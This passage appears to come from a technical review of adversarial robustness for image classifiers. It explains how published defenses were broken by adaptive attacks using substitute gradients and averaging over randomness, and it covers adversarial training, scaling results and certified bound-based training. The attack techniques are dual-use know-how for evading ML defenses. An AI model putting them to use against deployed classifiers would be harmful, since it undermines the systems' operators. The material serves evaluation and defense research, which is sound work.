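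τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a colour value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. So does 0.69, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

The encoding removes the gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Between thresholds the code doesn't change, so its slope is zero, and at a threshold it jumps, so it has no slope. Yet with ten levels, more than half of all colour values lie within 8/255 of a threshold. An attacker who pushes a value across one flips an input to the network from 0 to 1, a far bigger change than 8/255.

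Ordinary PGD cannot work on these discrete codes, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that searches over them, called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). Against a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, LS-PGA lowered accuracy only to 50%. They then used seven steps of LS-PGA to generate images for adversarial training, and accuracy under LS-PGA rose to about 80%.

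Athalye and colleagues kept the true code on the forward pass. On the backward pass they replaced it with a function that has a usable slope:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For a colour value of 0.66, the substitute gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up gives back the true code. The paper specifies rounding down, which would turn every entry here into zero. Each of the six non-zero entries rises at the same rate as x, so the attacker can again estimate how the loss depends on the colour value. This gradient is inexact but good enough over many steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass too made the attack many times less effective, presumably because the network had never trained on inputs of that kind.

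This attack lowered the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from 80% to 30%. PGD training without the encoding keeps about 47% at the same ε, so the encoding made the model less robust.

The cause was the weak attack used in training. LS-PGA failed on half the test images even against a network with almost no robustness, so during training it must often have returned images far from the worst that the budget allowed. Training therefore lowered a loss that was well below the true inner maximum of the min-max objective. The network learned to withstand LS-PGA but not stronger attacks, much like the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step attacks.

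The designers' own results gave reason to doubt their evaluation with LS-PGA. Their model was 80% accurate under LS-PGA but only 67% accurate against attacks generated on a separate network that had undergone conventional adversarial training. LS-PGA, which uses the model's weights, should have been the stronger attack, because an attacker who can see the weights can do everything that one who cannot see them can do.

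### Thirteen defenses from later conferences

Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of designers testing their defenses with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented all of them. They selected defenses that illustrated different ideas and published every result, which rules out cherry-picking by outcome, but the thirteen are not a random sample of the field.

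They write that almost all thirteen came with some adaptive evaluation, although their own accounts of the defenses mention three that lacked an explicit one. None of the successful attacks needed a new technique. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own, or had stopped it too early. One defense, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, had a reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 under attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered that to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

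Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one of the thirteen defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive. It trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images. In one version, the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to all the others. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered it by one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably real, but it is less than PGD training alone provides.

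Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen, owed nearly all its robustness to adversarial training. It blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Applied to an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 42.5%, it seemed to raise that figure to about 57%. An attack that computed gradients through the blending step lowered it to 43.9%.

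### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), Xiao and colleagues deliberately masked gradients, which many designers do by accident. They used a function that keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. In a phrase that Tramèr and colleagues quote, this function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept one output in ten.

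Suppose a layer has four outputs, 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and k is 2. The layer passes on 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.02, the layer passes on 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0, so two of the next layer's inputs jump by about 3. Over many layers, these switches turn the loss into a jagged series of steps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the model's scores along a random direction and saw repeated jumps within a change of 0.1% of the colour range, which is about a thirtieth of an 8/255 budget. The gradient at any point is correct for the step that the image is on, but can't be used to predict the next one.

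The original tests used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and ran each attack only once. The designers also attacked a separately trained copy of the model and tried the resulting images on the original, which they regarded as the strongest attack possible without gradients. Such transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the designers did not consider an attacker who could query the model itself.

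When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD against k-Winners-Take-All for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated sharply and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which largely cancels the small jumps in the loss and leaves the overall trend. After 100 such steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defense fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. A network of the same design, ResNet-18, keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. k-Winners-Take-All had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, again because the training attack could not find strong adversarial examples.

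AutoAttack's tests used a different k-Winners-Take-All network, a DenseNet-121, whose accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.50% and then to 7.40%. RobustBench warns readers not to attribute the 0.16% to it. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the designers presented k-Winners-Take-All as barely reducing clean accuracy, but this network's clean accuracy was 79.28%, about eight points below that of Mądry and colleagues' model.

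### ME-Net

ME-Net treats an image as a matrix, deletes a large share of the entries at random, and fills the gaps using matrix estimation, which assumes that the full matrix has a simple underlying structure. The classifier trains on these reconstructions, and each test image goes through a new random deletion and reconstruction before it is classified. This process is meant to destroy small adversarial changes. *ME-Net* (2019) reports consistent improvements on the best previous robustness across several datasets, under strong attacks both with and without access to the weights.

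Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net because it resembled earlier defenses that had failed, yet its designers had tested it thoroughly. To get gradients through the reconstruction, the designers treated it on the backward pass as if it returned the image unchanged. But they computed each gradient from a single random deletion instead of averaging over many. They also restarted the attack several times, which doesn't make up for the lack of averaging.

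The first attack by Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' results at ε = 8/255, with 35% accuracy for a normally trained ME-Net and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletion patterns at each step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. The same ResNet-18 design keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net too made adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that, as with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training rarely found the worst changes, because it did not average over the randomness.

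When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's normally trained classifier alone, without pixel deletion or reconstruction, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, whereas PGD reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. They also found that one of the reconstruction methods returned roughly the same image with the gaps still in it. Training on images with missing pixels may therefore give some robustness by itself, though far less than the designers had reported for the full system.

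Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both kinds of ME-Net, on k-Winners-Take-All and on Mądry and colleagues' model, which allows a comparison under one evaluator and practically one budget:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
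| ME-Net alone | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |

The AutoAttack evaluation of ME-Net averaged gradients over 20 random draws and used 1,000 test images, because each image takes so long to process. The networks differ in architecture, so a gap of a few points would mean little. But the published robust accuracies of k-Winners-Take-All and adversarially trained ME-Net are more than five points higher than that of PGD training, while their accuracies under AutoAttack are 18 to 26 points lower.

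### Cascade adversarial training

The other ICLR 2018 defense whose claim held up is much weaker than PGD training. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) wanted the benefits of training on many-step attacks without running such an attack on the network at every update. They noticed that many-step attacks transfer well between networks trained in the same way, so they first trained one network on single-step attacks and generated many-step attacks on it. They then trained a second network on a mixture of clean images, those many-step images and fresh single-step attacks on that second network.

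They also added a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked version. An image's embedding is the list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the class scores. The penalty pushes the network to give the two images similar embeddings.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 91.5%. Its accuracy was 42.5% under the multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method with a budget of four pixel levels out of 255 (about 0.015), compared with 9.2% for a network trained only on single-step attacks. But with that budget the attack takes only five steps of one level each, so it is fairly weak.

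Na and colleagues also ran an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 test images, ten from each class. Only 15 needed a change of more than four levels. The count was 16 for a variant whose extra training images came from single-step attacks on an ordinary network. With so few images, chance alone could move these counts by about seven either way.

These results are the source of the 16% accuracy claim that Athalye and colleagues could not lower. PGD training keeps over 70% at the same budget. The claim survived because Na and colleagues had tested their model properly and so claimed only a modest figure. If they had reported only the five-step attack, they would have claimed 42.5% for the same network, and an outsider could have cut that figure by more than half with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

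In return for its weaker protection, cascade training cost less clean accuracy. The network kept 91.5%, against 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' best network.

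## Later adversarial training and what its gains cost

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The top model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71% at the same ε. Like nearly all the leaderboard's best models, it was still adversarially trained. The gains came mostly from more training images, but also from a new loss, earlier stopping and larger networks.

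### How RobustBench ranks defenses

A leaderboard needs one test that works on every entry, and AutoAttack is unreliable on some kinds of defense. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, such as those that turn colour values into discrete codes. To attack these, someone has to choose a substitute function by hand for each defense. They also exclude classifiers with random components. Averaging gradients over the randomness is not always enough to attack them, and the same image can get different answers on different runs, so robust accuracy would need another definition. They exclude classifiers that run an optimization for each input, as Defense-GAN does, because computing gradients through it is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation.

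They think uncertified defenses of these kinds mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admit that their rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. ME-Net does not qualify because it is random, but k-Winners-Take-All does because it is deterministic and its gradients, though misleading, are not zero.

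Entrants to the leaderboard must have a public paper and share their model's weights, at least with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An evaluation is flagged as "potentially unreliable" if it triggered AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack. Only two of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking carry this flag, though many older entries are marked "unknown". Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. Models are ranked by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation.

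### From 44.04% to 73.71%

These entries show how the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
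| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network, same number of synthetic images | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
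| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the April 2026 leader, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

At least one newer model has a higher reported figure. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. They report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in their results table). RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026, so this claim has had less public testing than the others.

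### The TRADES loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. For Mądry and colleagues' model, the natural error is 12.86% and the boundary error is at least 43.10%, which add up to the 55.96% of test images that the model gets wrong under AutoAttack.

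TRADES, their training method, has a separate term for each part:

min over f of E[ L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the unaltered image x, y is the correct label, and x′ is any image within the budget around x. The first term rewards a correct answer on the unaltered image. The second penalizes the largest difference from f(x) that an allowed change can produce. In practice this difference is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, which is zero if they match. The weight 1/λ, often written β, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

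PGD training computes the loss only on the attacked image. With two classes, suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% under attack, while a second gives it 60% on both. Under PGD training, both networks have a loss of 0.51. Under TRADES with 1/λ = 6, the first has a loss of 0.11 + 6 × 0.23, or about 1.46, and the second has a loss of only 0.51. A large weight therefore favours a stable but less confident network over one that is confident on clean images, which can reduce clean accuracy.

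The experiments show this cost. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

In TRADES, raising 1/λ, the weight on robustness in the training loss, from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another five. The main TRADES model, a WideResNet-34-10 with 1/λ = 6, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.61%. AutoAttack lowered this to 53.08%, so most of the reported robustness held up.

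### Early stopping

Much of TRADES's advantage over PGD training depended on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured accuracy on attacked test images throughout. Accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. Ordinary training rarely shows this pattern, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

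TRADES overfits too. Its published result came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran the public code to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Under the attack used in the TRADES paper, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7%, about one percentage point above the published TRADES figure. On RobustBench, the early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues has 53.42% robust accuracy, nearly the same as TRADES, although it uses a network twice as wide.

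Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, so "Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" also tried choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images. This lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The paper then tested the standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking parts of images and blending images together, but none clearly beat early stopping. Only extra training images, combined with early stopping, improved on it significantly, raising the smaller network's robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%.

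### Why robustness needs more data

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are plenty for ordinary accuracy. But Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a PGD-trained network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

They also proved that robust learning needs more data in a simple setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to a fixed pattern for one class and to the negative of that pattern for the other. The pattern's entries are typically of size 1, while the noise is typically of a size proportional to d^(1/4), which is about 7 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Using a single labelled example as the classifier's weights is enough to get at most 1% error. Most of each weight is then noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier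 adds up thousands of products of weights and input values.

An ℓ∞ attacker can prevent this cancelling. In a linear model, the attacker can shift the score by εd times the average absolute weight, and noise has inflated the weights to about d^(1/4). The score is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so robust classification needs roughly ε²√d examples. According to the proof, no learning method can do much better, because robust accuracy is barely above chance with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples.

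The theorem applies to data made of patterns plus Gaussian noise. Photographs don't have that form, so it can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with binary features, in which a classifier that first applies a threshold needs no extra data to be robust. This fits the success of adversarial training on MNIST, where the network learned to apply thresholds.

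The extra examples don't need human labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the Gaussian setting and then tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label 500,000 more photographs from a larger collection, and used TRADES to train a new network on both sets. Accuracy under the strongest of their attacks was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On a dataset of house numbers, using true labels instead of the classifier's guesses added at most one percentage point.

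*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reported a four-point gain on CIFAR-10 from unlabelled images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides the clearest comparison on RobustBench, with entries for one architecture trained with and without extra data. With the extra data, the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy rises from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

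### Synthetic images

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step, can generate more images than anyone could collect. RobustBench lists the number of synthetic images under an entry's title but does not count them as extra data, so it classifies the 2024 leader as trained without extra data.

The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10% robust and 88.74% clean accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy with half as many images from a better generator. Both models trained for 2,000 epochs, each a pass through 50,000 images (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set).

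Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and synthetic images while training a smaller transformer. With real images alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, and removing all the real images lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a model only on synthetic images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

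Their best model used 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It used the TRADES loss with a weight of 5 and ten steps of PGD on each training image. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, which at their reported speed takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

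### Scaling laws and a projected ceiling

To find out how far more computation could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. They used synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images, from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data it is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

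where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes E. Worse synthetic images raise both B and E.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger model.

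Even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. This estimate extrapolates to about a billion times the computation used for the 2024 leader, so a small error in the fitted exponents could change it enormously. The fit also covers only WideResNets. Other architectures may follow a better curve, since Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the leader with a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, from a weaker generator.

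Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, the team's average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. By their criteria, which also counted answers from GPT-4, 727 of these images were "invalid". Some no longer showed any clear object. Others, such as an attacked horse, looked like a different animal, and most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network.

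Croce and colleagues chose 8/255 because, in the literature, a change of that size was assumed not to alter an image's true class. If the human study is right, it does alter the true class of about 7% of test images, so no classifier should be expected to score 100%. Excluding those images raises the leading model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

The study is small, and its participants knew what it was about. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so the 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the usual sense, and an attack designed to fool people might lower it further. Still, the best networks score about 17 points below the human estimate, so ambiguous images explain only part of their errors.

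### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of every defended model on RobustBench with that of undefended models. The leader scores 93.68% and the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.50%, so the leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images. On average, the 98 models in the 8/255 ranking are 12.01 points behind the best undefended model and 7.59 points behind an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The largest gap, 54.77 points, is for a small network trained to be certifiable.

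Adversarial training loses more accuracy on harder tasks. The average gap to an exactly matched architecture is 13.96 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.52 points on ImageNet, even though the perturbation budget there is only 4/255.

The matched comparisons may understate how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because many of the robust models had extra or synthetic training images and the ordinary networks did not. Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 extra photographs for both kinds of training. Ordinary training reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 6.7 points more than robust training, but the resulting network had no robustness.

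Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. In their constructed example, one feature predicts the class reliably but not perfectly, and many others are each weakly correlated with the class. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but a small ℓ∞ change can reverse them all at once. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the single reliable feature and is wrong whenever that feature is, no matter how much data it is trained on.

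Zhang, Xing and colleagues give another example, in which the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that has learned the strips is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, because the next strip is never more than ε away. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack. However, the attacker in this example moves the input into a region that really belongs to the other class, much like the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The example shows that an attack budget can be too large for the task, which is a different problem from a weak classifier.

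Both examples prove that a conflict can exist, but they don't show how large it is for photographs. The TRADES experiments show a clear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when the training data are fixed. But from 2017 to 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, while the clean accuracy of those models rose by 6.5 points. Much of the original loss in clean accuracy therefore came from having too little data and too small a network. It remains unclear whether the rest is unavoidable.

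### High-ranking defenses that fell

Two defenses on RobustBench seemed to make an existing adversarially trained network more robust, but under adaptive attacks both were less robust than the network they started from.

MeanSparse (2024) is meant to block small adversarial changes by replacing a trained network's internal values with their average when they are close to it. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' best model raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the replacement step has no useful gradient. When evaluators substituted a smooth function on the backward pass and reran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, accuracy fell to 73.10%. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the same network without MeanSparse.

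The first model's figure dropped by only 2.18 points, so it was still robust, but the drop exceeded the 1.57 points it had gained over the original network, so the claim that it was more robust than that network failed. AutoAttack had not raised its warning flag for either model. Bunzel still describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%, taken from the AutoAttack column instead of the best known one.

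The other defense, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), adds a neural ODE, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The equation is designed so that slightly different inputs settle to the same result. With this component added to a network that had 66.56% robust accuracy, the full model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. This time the evaluation did trigger the flag. Evaluators attacked the original network and tested the resulting images on the full model. Combined with AutoAttack, these images lowered the full model's accuracy to 64.20%.

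Plain adversarially trained networks have been far more stable. RobustBench lists a second evaluation for several of them that adds the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack, and the addition lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The 2024 leader is also a plain adversarially trained network, and the leaderboard records no attack that reduces its robust accuracy below 73.71%.

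## Certified training by propagating bounds through the network

Even a long attack can miss an adversarial example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points on a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same ε that made the network classify it as a two.

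Exhaustive search is too slow for large networks. A faster way to get a certificate is to compute bounds on the network's class scores that hold for any attack within the budget. These certificates are deterministic, unlike those from adding random noise to the input.

### A certificate by hand

A neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 1 and −2 outputs 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the first ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The output is lowest when the first input is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, which gives 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The output therefore lies in [−0.2, 0.4], and after a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, it lies in [0, 0.4].

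Suppose the network also has a second neuron with weights 1 and 1, and the two neurons output h₁ and h₂. The last layer gives the correct class a score of h₁ + h₂ and the only wrong class a score of 2h₁.

| Quantity | Value without an attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.5 and 0.2 | [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3] |
| h₁ | 0.1 | [0, 0.4] |
| h₂ | 0.7 | [0.5, 0.9] |
| Correct class, h₁ + h₂ | 0.8 | [0.5, 1.3] |
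| Wrong class, 2h₁ | 0.2 | [0, 0.8] |

The intervals are 0.2 wide at the input, 0.4 after the first layer and 0.8 at the output. An input has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Here the correct class could score as low as 0.5 and another class as high as 0.8, so the input has no certificate.

It fails only because the intervals are too wide. They allow h₁ to be 0 in one score and 0.4 in the other, although h₁ has the same value in both. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by bounding the difference between the scores directly. The correct class leads by (h₁ + h₂) − 2h₁ = h₂ − h₁, which is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the input is certified.

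The true smallest lead is 0.3. The interval method still underestimates it because it sets the first input to 0.6 when it maximizes h₁ and to 0.4 when it minimizes h₂. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies this arithmetic to a whole network. It describes each interval by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

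μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method simply applies the function to both ends of the interval. Bounding an image this way takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Gowal and colleagues train the network on a mixture of two losses:

κ · L(z, y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y)

Here z holds the class scores for the unaltered image and y is the correct label. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. No attacker within the budget can produce a higher loss than L(ẑ, y).

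PGD training lowers a loss that may be below the true inner maximum, which is the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. The interval loss is never below that maximum, so lowering it also limits the loss any attack can cause. If the interval loss for an image falls below ln 2, the network is certified to classify that image correctly under every allowed perturbation.

The intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the second loss is of little use. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary.

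IBP takes little compute. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result they list. Clean accuracy was 49.49%. They later told another research group that the certified result also required an extra PGD training loss, which was not in the published recipe, and that without it certified accuracy was about 27%.

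### Linear relaxations

Interval bounds ignore how neurons depend on shared inputs. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had already proposed a method that captures some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input instead of constants.

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If both are positive or both are negative, the ReLU is already linear over that range. If l is negative and u is positive, its graph has a bend, and Wong and Kolter enclose it in a triangle. The output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph:

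output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₁ in the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so h₁ is at most ⅔(z + 0.2), where z is x₁ − 2x₂. The other neuron's input is always positive, so h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The lead of the correct class is therefore at least

x₁ + x₂ − ⅔(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2) = ⅓x₁ + 2⅓x₂ − 0.13

This is lowest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is 0.23. The interval method gave 0.1, and the true value is 0.3. The difference can affect whether an input is certified. If the last layer added 0.15 to the score of the wrong class, the interval method would fail to certify this input, but the linear relaxation would still succeed.

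Finding the smallest lead within all the triangles for a whole network means solving a linear program, a kind of optimization problem. Standard software can do this, but too slowly to repeat it for every training image. Wong and Kolter instead used the program's dual, a companion problem in which any allowed solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the lead. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution.

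Most of the computation goes into finding l and u for every hidden neuron, because each layer's limits require a similar calculation back through all the layers before it. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU and used between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet without further shortcuts.

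### Why the bound must be part of training

A bound that is useless on an ordinarily trained network can be nearly exact on a network trained with it. Wong and Kolter compared two networks of the same design on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The ordinarily trained network had 18.32% accuracy under PGD and zero certified accuracy. The network trained with their bound in the loss had 95.89% accuracy under PGD and 94.18% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.93% to 98.20%.

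Interval bounds improve in the same way during training. After training with IBP, Gowal and colleagues checked each CIFAR-10 test image with a solver that can determine exactly whether the image is vulnerable, given enough time. They allowed ten minutes per image and used a looser linear program if the solver ran out of time. They counted any image still undecided as vulnerable. This much slower procedure certified 32.04% of images at ε = 8/255, compared with 31.56% for plain interval arithmetic on the same network.

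A network can become so well suited to one bound that other bounds fail on it. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained small networks with IBP and then certified them in three ways. CROWN is a linear relaxation that is usually tighter than Wong and Kolter's because it adapts the lower line for each neuron.

| Dataset and budget | Certified with intervals | With CROWN | With Wong and Kolter's bound |
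|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 41.25% | 39.17% | 37.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% |

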